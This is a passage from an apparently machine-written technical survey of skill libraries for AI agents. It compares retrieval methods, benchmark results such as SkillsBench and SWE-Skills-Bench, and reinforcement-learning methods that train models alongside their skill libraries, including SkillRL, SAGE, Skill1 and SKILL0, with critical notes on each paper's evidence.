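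Of the 75 requests, 51 need several skills. SkillRouter put every skill needed in its top ten for only 35.3% of these, slightly less than the larger system's 38.2%. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) points out that two relevant skills may not work together.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the search results to four coding agents. The agents completed 14.9% of tasks without skills, 27.6% with SkillRouter's top result and 32.7% when given the right skills. They completed 25.8% with the larger retriever's top result, so better search had only a modest effect on completed tasks. With SkillRouter's top ten results, they completed 27.8%, almost the same as with its top one.

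### From the shortlist to the finished task

Su, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, followed skills from the search to the final answer. They wrote 636 skills for 5,400 existing test questions and mixed them with 25,626 skills from the web. The table shows the share of questions for which the right skill came first, using keyword search (BM25), an embedding model (BGE), or keyword search followed by a language model that reordered the top 50:

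| Search method (%) | Theorems | Logic | Tool use | Medical calculators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 29.3 |
| BGE | 66.8 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 41.4 |
| BM25, then Qwen3-32B | 77.4 | 31.4 | 43.7 | 91.2 |

Logic was probably hard because the rule of reasoning that solves a puzzle is rarely stated in it. Keyword and embedding searches also found different skills. Alternating their results, which is cruder than AutoSkill's hybrid score, often put more of the right skills in the top ten but didn't improve the top result over BM25. A language model did much better but costs more. In *SkillSeek*, a method that used a separate agent to refine the skills cost $51.30 in total, compared with $27.41 for running the tasks without skills.

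Su and colleagues then compared several ways of giving the search results to a model. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly:

| Method (%) | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 47.8 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| Full text of the top BM25 result | 52.7 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
| Model must pick one skill from the top 50 | 59.2 | 62.4 | 62.8 |
| Model may open skills from the top 50 | 48.5 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
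| Right skill supplied | 64.4 | 67.2 | 67.5 |

All three models did best when they had to pick a skill before starting work. Like the results in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, this suggests that making the choice a separate step can help. Letting agents decline a skill helped in the Library Drift experiments, but agents often decline skills that would have been useful.

When Su and colleagues gave the model the full text of the right skill along with two, four or eight similar but wrong ones, accuracy fell as the number of wrong skills grew. Accuracy fell less when the model saw only names and descriptions and opened the full text itself.

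The newest models tested were better at opening no skill when the shortlist was useless. GPT-5.4 opened a skill in 36.6% of cases when the top 50 included a right one and in only 3.6% when it didn't. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 73.7% and 64.1%. But GPT-5.4 still opened nothing from most of the useful shortlists, and needing help made it only slightly more likely to open a skill. With a right skill on the shortlist, it opened one for 40.2% of the questions it had got wrong without skills and for 34.4% of those it had got right.

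## How much skill libraries improve results

An agent may find the right skill and still perform no better. Measured benefits range from large gains to none, and much of the difference comes from which tasks and skills the researchers chose.

### How SkillsBench works

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test that many of the methods above use. Each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment) with data files, a reference solution and a verifier. The verifier, a script, checks the agent's output, for instance that a computed distance is within a set tolerance. The agent passes only if every check succeeds, and no language model judges the result.

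For the current version, 142 contributors submitted 400 tasks and the maintainers accepted 87. A person had to write each task's instruction without naming the skill to use, and the reference solution had to pass the verifier. Skills had to suit a whole class of tasks, so they couldn't contain a task's file names, expected answers or exact commands. The contributors estimated that 81 of the 87 tasks would take a specialist at least an hour.

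Agents attempt the tasks with no skills, with curated skills or with skills that a model has just written. In one task, they must identify which river stations are at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised statistical rules and passed 1.9% of attempts. With a curated skill that described the US Geological Survey's standard method and listed the functions that implement it, they passed 68.5%.

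SkillsBench favours skills by design. Its maintainers tested the tasks with and without skills and rejected those that agents could do without procedural guidance. They also chose high-quality skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the maintainers' own scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The benchmark therefore estimates how much a good skill helps on a task that needs one, which is probably more than a typical downloaded skill helps.

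### Curated skills in the two versions

The first version, from February 2026, tested seven combinations of a model and agent software on 84 tasks, with five attempts at each. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. The gain was 4.5 percentage points in software engineering and 51.9 in healthcare.

The revised version has 87 tasks, 18 combinations with newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and three attempts per task. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The newer models started higher than those in the earlier version but gained about as much (16.6 points compared with 16.2), though the comparison is loose because the tasks also changed. Skills also made up for some differences between models. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of tasks with skills, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 passed without them (32.7%).

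The ten tasks that benefited most account for 46% of the total gain (670 of $87 \times 16.6 \approx 1{,}444$ points). They improved by an average of 67.0 points, while the other 77 improved by an average of about 10.

Agents did worse with skills on 13 tasks. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills and found that some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy procedure or replaced a better approach the agent would have taken itself. But the evidence that these skills do harm is weak, because even the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to only 4 of the 54 attempts at a task under each condition and could easily be due to chance.

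The advice to keep skills short also rests on limited evidence. Tasks with short or standard-length skills gained 19.0 to 21.5 points, while those with the longest skills gained 0.7. But the last group had only five tasks, which may also differ from the others in ways besides skill length.

### Self-generated skills

In the first version, the agent had to write down useful procedures before it started the task. Li and colleagues tried this with five of the seven combinations and got an average pass rate of 21.0%. The same five scored 22.3% without skills, so the loss was 1.3 points. (The 24.3% baseline covers all seven combinations, so it isn't the right comparison.) The abstract of the first version summarises this as no average benefit, and later papers such as *MIND-Skill* repeat it. That is a fair summary of the first result, but the revised version found a much larger loss:

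| Pass rate (%) | No skills | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, average of five | 22.3 | 21.0 | 38.8 |
| Revised, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Revised, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Revised, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

In the three revised tests, curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-generated skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. The revision changed the models, the tasks and the procedure for writing skills. One session now writes the skills using skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing other skills, and is told not to solve the task. A second session then attempts the task with those skills but without the first session's reasoning.

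Part of the loss seems to come from this arrangement. Li and colleagues examined a few runs, chosen because results differed widely between conditions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the generated skills. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial, and on a 3D-modelling task the first session used up the whole trial. That session produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

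Other runs failed because the skill was wrong. One skill stated that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent followed it and reported a mass that was off by a factor of 1,000. The maintainers later changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading too, so this is not a clear example of a wrong skill. In the clearest success, the generated skill listed the faulty components of that particular app and every label the verifier would check, which made it closer to an answer key than a reusable procedure.

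### Skill∞: writing skills with feedback

The first version of SkillsBench concluded that effective skills require human expertise. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, provide strong evidence against this. In October 2026, they tested several ways of writing skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna running in Codex and five attempts per task:

| Source of the skills | Pass rate (%) |
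|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-generated | 42.9 |
| Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimiser | 54.5 |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9 |
| People (curated) | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ with improved instructions | 60.7 |

Self-generated skills lowered the score by 2.6 points here, and skill-creator raised it by 2.5. Both changes are much smaller than the losses in the revised SkillsBench, which is another reason to think the two-session procedure caused some of those losses.

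Skill∞ starts with an almost empty skill for each task. An agent attempts the training tasks with it, and a second agent (the "meta agent") reads the record of those attempts, the verifier's results, the source code of the verifier's tests and the reference solutions. The meta agent writes one or two revised skills, gets a score for each on validation tasks, and has a separate reviewer check them. It can try up to four revisions. A model that writes a skill in one pass has none of this information, so it can't find out that a guess, such as the one about millimetres, is wrong.

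The meta agent follows a "meta-skill", a document that explains how to improve skills. Tao and colleagues had the meta agent revise this document too, using the same procedure. When a revised skill only tied with the previous one, the meta agent accepted it 83% of the time under the original meta-skill and 54% under the revised one. The rate fell because the revised meta-skill required evidence of progress on the failure that the revision targeted. The success rate was 4.8 points higher with the revised meta-skill.

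The value of Skill∞'s results depends heavily on whether its training tasks differ enough from its test tasks. The paper names separate training, validation and test sets, but it takes its data from SkillEvolver and doesn't explain how the sets differ for each of the 83 skills. If they are close variants, access to the tests and reference solutions could let a skill include much of the answer. One published skill, for exporting parts of a 3D scene, reproduces rules that the meta agent had found in the program that generates the correct output. It also gives a complete command with file paths, which SkillsBench's rules might not allow in a curated skill. The same kind of 3D-scene task helped to improve the meta-skill, so the tasks used to improve it may also overlap with the test tasks.

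The lead over curated skills is also small, at 4.3 points, or between three and four tasks out of 83. Curated skills were better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Skill∞ also did better with another model and with different agent software, by 5.3 and 3.6 points. Models seem able to write skills about as useful as curated ones when they have detailed feedback. It is less certain that those skills work equally well on less similar tasks.

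*SkillLearnBench* (2026) compares four ways of writing a skill: in one pass, with revision after the agent's own review, with revision guided by a teacher, and through a structured skill-writing process. More rounds of revision helped when the feedback came from outside, but not when the agent reviewed itself. Learned skills worked best on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow and could worsen results on open-ended ones. The benchmark is small, with 20 tasks and 100 versions between them.

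### Learning from earlier runs

A working agent rarely receives reference solutions, but it can learn from a series of related tasks. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics) from easier to harder. After each task, the agent received feedback from the evaluator and could write or revise skills for later tasks. In the comparison condition, they erased the agent's history and skills before every task.

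Working through the sequence helped in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks with valid output under both conditions. GPT-5.3-Codex improved most in healthcare, where its average score on all tasks rose from 0.379 to 0.614 out of 1.

These gains might come from the skills or from remembering earlier tasks and feedback. To separate the two, Guan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare with the full history but no skill library. Averaged over the six combinations of model and field, the score was 0.465 with no memory, and the skill library did no better than the history alone (0.568 versus 0.569).

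Some of the improvement may have little to do with procedures. On healthcare questions that required an exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32.1% to 85.7% both with skills and with history alone, possibly because feedback taught it the expected answer format. Skills helped more on tasks with reusable procedures or strict output rules, while the full history was often better for open-ended work. A library could also be useful when the history no longer fits in the context window. The older GPT-4o stored more skills than the newer models but reused them less often.

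*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests a shorter cycle, in which an agent attempts a task, writes a skill based on that attempt and starts again from scratch with the skill. It compares this with using no skill and with writing one before the first attempt, and it counts the cost of writing the skill. The effects were mixed. With the agent system OpenClaw, some runs with skills stayed near the baseline and others did far worse. Together with the gains of at most 3.8 points that Kang and colleagues got from past runs, these results suggest that an agent's own experience is a much weaker source of skills than the detailed feedback in Skill∞.

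### Public skills on real repositories

SkillsBench selects tasks that need skills, but people often install a public skill without knowing whether they need it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 98 public software-engineering skills with a real GitHub repository. A model wrote ten programming requirements from each skill, along with tests to check them. Four combinations of model and agent software attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without it, making 3,920 pairs of attempts.

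On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without skills and 76.9% with them. A likely explanation is that the models already knew most of what these skills contained, which fits the small gain in software engineering in the first version of SkillsBench. Selection errors can't explain the result, because the agent received the skill's full text at the start of each run. The choice of requirements can't explain it either, because a model derived them from the skills' own contents, which should have favoured the skills.

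Han and colleagues classify four skills as helpful, two as harmful and 92 as having no detectable effect. With only ten requirements per skill, they could have missed modest effects. Some of the six effects they found could also be due to chance, since testing 98 ineffective skills at the usual 5% threshold would flag about five. The largest positive and negative effects are more convincing because they recurred in all four combinations.

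The most helpful skill explains how to use Viper, a library for handling a program's settings. It raised the share of checks passed from 59.6% to 77.3%. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 of the 40 without it, where they often wrote a fragile substitute instead. The most harmful skill, on asynchronous Python code, lowered the share from 83.2% to 66.2%.

A skill can also mislead an agent because it closely matches the task. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to add four workflow files to the `ci/` folder. Without a skill, it passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a suitable template but placed it in `.github/workflows/`, the usual location on GitHub. With the skill, the agent copied the location along with the template and failed 14 checks.

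The same skill can be useful to one agent and redundant for another. A skill for the testing tool Vitest added 41.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, mainly because it got the agent to install the project's dependencies and run the tests. The other three combinations of model and agent harness nearly always did both without the skill.

### Tasks that a skill breaks

Like SkillGen, Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, count the tasks that skills fix separately from those they break. They tested three agents on 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. Each agent had skill libraries from three different skill-writing tools. These are four of the 18 comparisons:

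| Agent's model and tasks | Skill-writing tool | Pass rate (%) | Fixed | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, spreadsheets | OpenAI | 63.3 → 64.3 | 45 | 41 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spreadsheets | OpenAI | 70.2 → 81.1 | 63 | 20 | +43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, documents | OpenAI | 72.3 → 77.7 | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, documents | Anthropic | 72.3 → 80.9 | 10 | 2 | +8 |

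In the first row, the average rose by one percentage point even though the agent, when given skills, failed 41 tasks it had solved without them. In the last two rows, the library that fixed fewer tasks had the better result because it broke fewer. Across all 18 comparisons, the libraries fixed 553 tasks and broke 324, counting tasks separately in each comparison. All 18 averages rose, but only three gains remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, all for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

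The skills probably didn't cause all 324 failures. Each agent attempted a task only once per condition, and an agent that succeeds half the time will often pass one attempt and fail the next even when nothing has changed. GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks, yet each library appeared to fix 28 to 30 tasks and break 23 to 27. About one task in seven therefore changed its result. The spreadsheet grader also marked some correct formulas as wrong because it couldn't calculate them, which accounts for 32 of the 243 broken spreadsheet tasks.

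When an agent's results change even though it opened no skills, Tank and Nama attribute some of the changes to "osmosis", meaning that the skill names and descriptions in the prompt affect the agent. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a question about customs duties correctly without skills but gave the same wrong answer with each of the three libraries, without opening any skills. Two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs", which might have steered it to different figures. But there was only one run without skills, so the correct answer might have been luck. Running the agent several times with no library, with descriptions alone and with full skills would show whether the descriptions caused the error.

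The evidence that skills cause harm is stronger where the agent read a skill and then went wrong. One author examined the 81 broken document questions and judged that in 59 of them the skill had led the agent to misread its sources. One question asked for the difference in public-works spending between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 found the right figures and calculated $549 - 407 = 142$ million dollars. With the skills, it followed their instructions for navigating the documents, took 949 as the 1934 figure and calculated $949 - 407 = 542$ million dollars.

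## Training a model and its library together

The methods described so far improve the skills and leave the model unchanged. But a model can make poor use of skills if nobody has trained it to follow them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, prompted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write reusable functions while working on AppWorld tasks. The model completed 30.7% of tasks when it could reuse those functions and 34.7% when it started each task with an empty library. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ReSkill*, gave an untrained Qwen3-4B a ready-made library for ALFWorld, which raised its success rate from 35.0% to at most 57.5%. Reinforcement learning without any skills reached 75.3%.

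Developers can train a model with skills in its context and revise the library as the model improves. A better model no longer needs some of the old skills, but it needs different ones to fix its remaining failures. ReSkill, a system by He and colleagues, reached 89.8% on ALFWorld when it updated the model and the library throughout training, 79.4% when it finished the library first, and 71.3% when it finished training the model first.

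### SkillRL and its SkillBank

SkillRL, the system of Xia and colleagues, works in five steps:

1. Qwen2.5-7B attempts the training tasks, and o3 turns the trajectories into skills. From a success, o3 extracts the decisions that mattered. For a failure, it records where the attempt went wrong, the faulty reasoning, what the agent should have done and a rule for avoiding the mistake.
2. The skills go into a library called SkillBank, which starts with 12 general skills and 43 task-specific ones. A general skill for ALFWorld advises searching every plausible place once before going back to any of them. A task-specific one, for tasks with two objects, advises securing the first before looking for the second.
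3. In a "cold start", o3 writes examples of how to solve tasks with the help of skills (7,500 for ALFWorld and 2,400 for WebShop), and SkillRL fine-tunes Qwen on them.
4. GRPO then trains the model with skills in its prompt. The prompt contains every general skill and up to six task-specific skills whose embeddings are close to that of the task description.
5. Every five training steps, SkillRL tests the model on validation tasks. If the success rate for a task type is below 40%, o3 reads up to ten of the failures and writes up to three new skills.

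By the end of training, SkillBank has 100 skills. The paper describes refining ineffective skills, but its published prompt instructs o3 only to produce new ones, and its algorithm only adds skills to the library. *SkillForge* criticises this because a wrong or outdated skill can stay in the library indefinitely.

The table shows success rates for the full system and for versions with one part changed:

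| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without skills | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| SkillRL | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| No new skills during training | 84.4 | 70.3 |
| Task-specific skills only | 76.8 | 61.4 |
| No cold start | 65.2 | 46.5 |
| Raw trajectories instead of skills | 61.7 | 50.2 |

Without the cold start, the model did much worse than it would have with no skills. Updating the library during training mattered less, adding 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 2.4 on WebShop.

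Xia and colleagues go too far in attributing SkillRL's whole 12.3-point lead over GRPO on ALFWorld to the skills, because SkillRL's model also learned from thousands of o3's demonstrations and the GRPO model didn't. A fairer comparison would give GRPO the same demonstrations with the skill text removed. A better training algorithm can also raise scores as much as the skills do. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for GiGPO, which uses no skills but assigns credit to individual steps. GiGPO scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, level with SkillRL. SkillRL's ALFWorld lead over GRPO was smaller when He and colleagues ran it on newer models, at 8.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 4.7 for Qwen3-8B.

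SkillRL's result for search-based question answering is weaker than its average score suggests. It averaged 47.1% over seven datasets, compared with 38.5% for Search-R1, but more than half of that lead comes from Bamboogle, where SkillRL scored 73.8% and Search-R1 scored 36.8%. On the other six datasets, the averages are 43.1% and 38.6%. When He and colleagues tested SkillRL on the seven datasets, it beat GRPO by only 0.5 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.2 with Qwen3-8B.

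SkillRL also needs a capable teacher. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced o3 as the teacher, the success rate fell to 42.5% on ALFWorld and 19.6% on WebShop. When the much larger Kimi-K2.5 served as its own teacher, its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 71.2% to 88.5%, close to the 91.4% it reached with o3.

### The credit problem

When an agent in training completes a task with a skill in its context, the reward doesn't show why it succeeded. Suppose the agent exports the sales report correctly and receives a reward of 1. The skill's warning about the time zone may have made the difference. If the agent chose that skill from several, the choice may deserve the credit. Or the model may have already learned to check the time zone, making the skill redundant.

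GRPO, as SkillRL uses it, can't separate these explanations. All eight attempts at a task have the same skills in the prompt, so comparing them shows which actions worked given those skills, but not whether the skills helped. If a new skill turned eight failures into eight successes, the model would learn nothing from the group. SkillRL avoids part of the problem by using a fixed search to select skills and o3 to write them, since the reward trains neither.

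SAGE, from Wang and colleagues, trains one model to write and use skills, and Skill1 trains one to select them as well. *Skill-R1* (Vishe, Surana and colleagues, 2026) and *SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) train only a skill writer and leave the model that solves the tasks (the solver) unchanged.

| Method | What it trains | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| SkillRL | Solver | Task success |
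| SAGE | Solver that also writes skills | Task success, with a bonus when a later task reuses a skill |
| Skill1 | One model that selects, uses and writes skills | A separate score for each ability, all based on task success |
| Skill-R1 | Writer | A rise in the solver's success rate after a revision |
| SkillComposer | Writer | No reward during training; it learns from skills that raised the solver's success rate |

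### SAGE: a bonus for reuse

AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three similar tasks. SAGE trains on pairs of tasks from the same scenario. For the dashboard, a pair might be exporting September's report and then October's. During the first task, the agent writes a function and calls it. If the function runs without errors, the agent can use it again in the second task.

Let $r^1$ and $r^2$ be the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, and let $u$ be 1 if the second attempt uses a skill from the first and 0 otherwise. SAGE's rewards are

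$$R^1 = r^1 + \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1]\,\mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u, \qquad R^2 = r^2 + \mathbf{1}[r^2 = 1]\,u,$$

where each bracketed condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent exports both reports and reuses its September function in October, each attempt earns 2 instead of 1. If the function leads to a failed export in October, neither attempt gets a bonus. The reward for writing a skill therefore depends on what happens when the agent uses it later. It still doesn't show that the function was necessary, since the agent might have exported October's report just as well without it.

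SAGE first fine-tunes the model on trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After both stages of training, the model completed 72.0% of AppWorld's standard test tasks and solved all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios. GRPO with neither a library nor the Claude trajectories reached 69.2% and 51.8%. Wang and colleagues report that SAGE also beat GRPO when both started from a fine-tuned model. SAGE scored 69.8% and 55.4% when task success was the only reward, so the bonus mainly helped the model complete whole scenarios.

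### Skill1: separate scores for selecting and writing

Skill1 starts with an empty library and uses no teacher. For each task, the model writes a search query, ranks the skills that the search returns and attempts the task with the top one. It then writes a new skill, which enters the library if the attempt succeeded.

The outcome $r$, which is 1 or 0, rewards both the query and the actions. To reward the ranking, Skill1 keeps a running average of outcomes for each skill,

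$$U(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,U(s) + \alpha\, r,$$

and gives the model a higher score the more closely its ranking matches the order of these averages. The reward for writing a skill is $r - \hat U$, where $\hat U$ is the highest average among the skills the search returned. If the best of these has an average of 0.7, a success earns 0.3 and a failure earns $-0.7$. This discourages the model from adding skills where the library already works well.

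These scores are crude measures of credit. Skill1 updates the average of every skill the search returns, including those the agent didn't use. The averages also rise when the model improves, as Ratchet's scores do. The writing reward depends on the attempt before the new skill, so a clear skill and a muddled one receive the same reward if the attempts before them went equally well.

Skill1 scored 97.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 90.2% when trained without the separate rewards for ranking and writing skills, and 80.9% when trained without a library. On WebShop, it succeeded 82.9% of the time, about ten points more than SkillRL. But by step 100 on ALFWorld, Skill1's library had reached its limit of 5,000 skills, while SkillRL's had 83. At that point, each Skill1 training step took 494 seconds, compared with 297 for GRPO.

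### Training only the writer

Skill-R1 judges skills using a solver that never changes, so a rise in the solver's success rate can't come from the solver's own learning. The solver is GPT-4o-mini, and the model being trained to write skills is Qwen3-4B. The solver attempts a question several times with one version of a skill, then the writer reads those attempts and their verified results and revises the skill. This can repeat for several rounds, which the paper calls generations.

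In generation $g$, attempt $i$ has reward $r_g^{(i)}$, and the average over all $K$ attempts is $\bar r_g$. The paper gives each attempt the advantage

$$A_g^{(i)} = \big(r_g^{(i)} - \bar r_g\big) + \lambda\,\big(\bar r_g - \bar r_{g-1}\big).$$

The first term compares attempts that used the same skill. These differences add up to zero, and every attempt in the generation has the same probability ratio $\rho_g$ for the writer, so they cancel out of the objective unless clipping takes effect. This leaves $K\lambda\rho_g(\bar r_g - \bar r_{g-1})$, so in practice the writer learns from the change in the solver's success rate after a revision. If that rate goes from two attempts in eight to five in eight, the change is $+0.375$. The paper sets this term to zero for the first revision, so under its equations the writer has almost nothing to learn from at that step, although the paper's curves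 show large gains in the early generations.

On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini answered 6.1% correctly without skills. It reached 30.9% when an untrained writer revised the skills and 41.8% when the trained writer did, so most of the gain came from the cycle of attempts and revisions. That cycle depends on the writer learning whether earlier answers to the same question were right, which an ordinary user wouldn't know. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a more demanding goal, valuing a skill by how it changes a fixed agent's behaviour on another task of the same kind.

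SkillComposer uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-4B writes candidate skills by creating one from a trajectory, merging two similar ones or improving one after a new attempt. The solver then tries the tasks with the candidate and with whatever it would replace, or with no skill if the candidate is newly created. SkillComposer keeps the candidate as a training example only if the success rate is at least 40 percentage points higher with it. This tests the skill's text directly, but the result is noisy. With five attempts using the skill and five without it, a useless new skill would pass about 17% of the time on a task that the solver gets right half the time.

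The trained writer helped a larger solver, Qwen3.5-27B, when it could write a skill for each test task and revise it over several attempts:

| Score (%) | τ²-Bench | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 83.5 | 79.7 |
| Untrained writer | 86.3 | 81.4 |
| Trained writer | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| Trained writer, library built in advance | 83.3 | 78.0 |

Training the writer added 1.7 points on each benchmark. The scores for skills revised during the test are somewhat inflated because Zhang and colleagues report the best round of revisions. A library built in advance didn't help this solver.

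### Testing skills on a changing model

ReSkill compares the old library with a proposed new one while the solver is still learning. In a GRPO group, some attempts use the old library and others use the new one. The task and the model are the same, so apart from chance, only the skills differ.

ReSkill estimates the success rate of each version of a skill by starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adding the real results. If the new version succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts, its estimated success rate is $(1+6)/(2+8) = 0.7$. If the old version succeeds in 4 of 8, its estimate is 0.5, and ReSkill accepts the new version. ReSkill gives more attempts to the version that is doing better and gradually discounts older results, because they come from an earlier state of the model.

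On ALFWorld, accepting every new version without a test lowered the success rate from 89.8% to 62.7%, below the 75.3% of GRPO without skills. Testing the versions but splitting the attempts evenly between them gave 73.2%, so the share of training that uses weak skills also matters. Mixing versions can also distort the credit the model gets for its own actions, because an attempt can earn a high advantage from having the better skill even if the agent acted no better than in other attempts.

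*SkillForge* takes a simpler approach and makes the agent request each skill by name, so the trajectory shows which skills the agent opened. It keeps a success rate for each skill, but these rates have the same weakness as Ratchet's scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, SkillForge scored 93.6% on ALFWorld and 83.0% on WebShop. In October 2026, *SkillScaffold* proposed another method of assigning credit to skills.

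### The trained models still receive skills

All of these systems put skills in the solver's context at inference. SkillRL still searches SkillBank for every new task, and Skill1 searches its library. With Skill-R1 and SkillComposer, the solver hasn't learned anything, so without the skill text it performs as before.

SAGE's model completed nearly as many tasks with an empty library (71.4%) as it did when it could reuse skills (72.0%). But without skills to reuse, the share of scenarios in which it solved all three tasks fell from 60.7% to 54.8%, and it needed 16.0 steps per task instead of 12.1. Two later methods try to remove this dependence on a library. SKILL0 starts from SkillRL's library and withdraws the skills during training, while SIRI trains a model to reproduce skill-guided behaviour without seeing the skill.

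## Removing skills from the prompt during reinforcement learning

Training puts little pressure on a model to memorize skills that are always in its prompt. The model may only get better at following the text, and may then fail once the text is removed. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by gradually removing the skills during training. The model starts with every skill in its prompt, has fewer in the middle of training and has none in the last stage.

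### SKILL0's curriculum

SKILL0 takes its skills from SkillRL's SkillBank and groups them by type of task, with six files for ALFWorld and five for search questions. The file for cleaning tasks, for example, gives a fixed order of steps: find the object, wash it at the sink, carry it to its destination and put it down.

Before training, Lu and colleagues set aside 1,000 tasks for validation and match each file with the tasks it should help with. Every ten training steps, the current model attempts those tasks with and without skills. The helpfulness of file $k$ is

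$$\Delta_k = \text{accuracy with the file} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

SKILL0 then filters out every file whose helpfulness is zero or negative, ranks the rest and selects the best ones up to a limit. With $N$ files and $S$ stages of training, the limit in stage $s$ is

$$M(s) = \left\lceil N \cdot \frac{S - s}{S - 1} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For ALFWorld, $N = 6$ and $S = 3$, which gives:

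- Stage 1: $6 \times 2/2 = 6$ files
- Stage 2: $6 \times 1/2 = 3$ files
- Stage 3: $6 \times 0/2 = 0$ files

Suppose the six files cover ALFWorld's six task types and a test in stage 2 gives these (invented) results:

| File | Accuracy with (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Helpfulness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 62 | +18 | Kept |
| Heat | 70 | 58 | +12 | Kept |
| Cool | 66 | 60 | +6 | Kept |
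| Look | 75 | 72 | +3 | Removed, over the limit |
| Pick two | 48 | 48 | 0 | Removed, no help |
| Pick | 91 | 93 | −2 | Removed, no help |

SKILL0's schedule removes the "look" file even though it still helps, and in stage 3 it removes the other three files regardless of their scores. The schedule can therefore remove a useful skill, although Lu and colleagues describe SKILL0 as withdrawing a skill only when the model no longer benefits from it.

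The paper's pseudocode also measures helpfulness a little differently. It compares using all the active files with using none, so one file could get credit for help that came from another.

### Reading the history from an image

SKILL0 also shortens the prompt by turning the agent's past observations and actions into an image of text, which a vision-language model then reads. This technique comes from *AgentOCR* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and is unrelated to internalisation. It saves tokens because a small image of a page can take up fewer tokens than the words on it.

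At each step, the model chooses a compression factor $c$ for the next picture. The software divides the height and width by $\sqrt{c}$, so $c = 1.44$ divides each side by 1.2 and leaves 69% of the area. Too much compression blurs the text. With $c$ fixed at 2, AgentOCR's 7B model kept 87.2% of the text-based agent's performance on ALFWorld but only 66.8% on search questions, where the pictures contain much denser text.

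To encourage compression, a successful attempt earns an extra $\lambda \ln(c)$, where $\lambda$ is a small weight and $c$ is the compression factor. Lu and colleagues define $c$ as above 0 and at most 1, which is almost certainly a mistake, because $\ln(c)$ would then never be positive and the term would penalize compression. SKILL0 prompts the model for a factor larger than 1.0, and Feng and colleagues, who introduced the reward, define $c$ as at least 1, which makes the term a bonus. AgentOCR's 3B model chose an average factor of 1.28, which with $\lambda = 0.01$ adds $0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$ to the reward.

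Even a bonus this small can dominate training. When all the attempts in a GRPO group succeed, their rewards differ only because of compression, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. This is probably why the average factor rose to 4.91 and success on ALFWorld fell to 45.3% when Feng and colleagues applied the bonus at every training step. When they applied it at every fifth step, success was 78.2%.

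### Results with 3B and 7B models

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion weights. AgentOCR is the closest comparison, since it uses the same kind of model and the same images but no skills. The table shows average scores, and only SkillRL had skills in its prompt during the test:

| Method (%) | ALFWorld, 3B | Search, 3B | ALFWorld, 7B | Search, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
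| GRPO on text | 79.9 | 36.4 | 81.8 | 41.9 |
| AgentOCR | 78.2 | 34.2 | 81.2 | 40.1 |
| SkillRL, with skills | 82.4 | 38.9 | 89.9 | 47.1 |
| SKILL0 | 87.9 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 44.4 |

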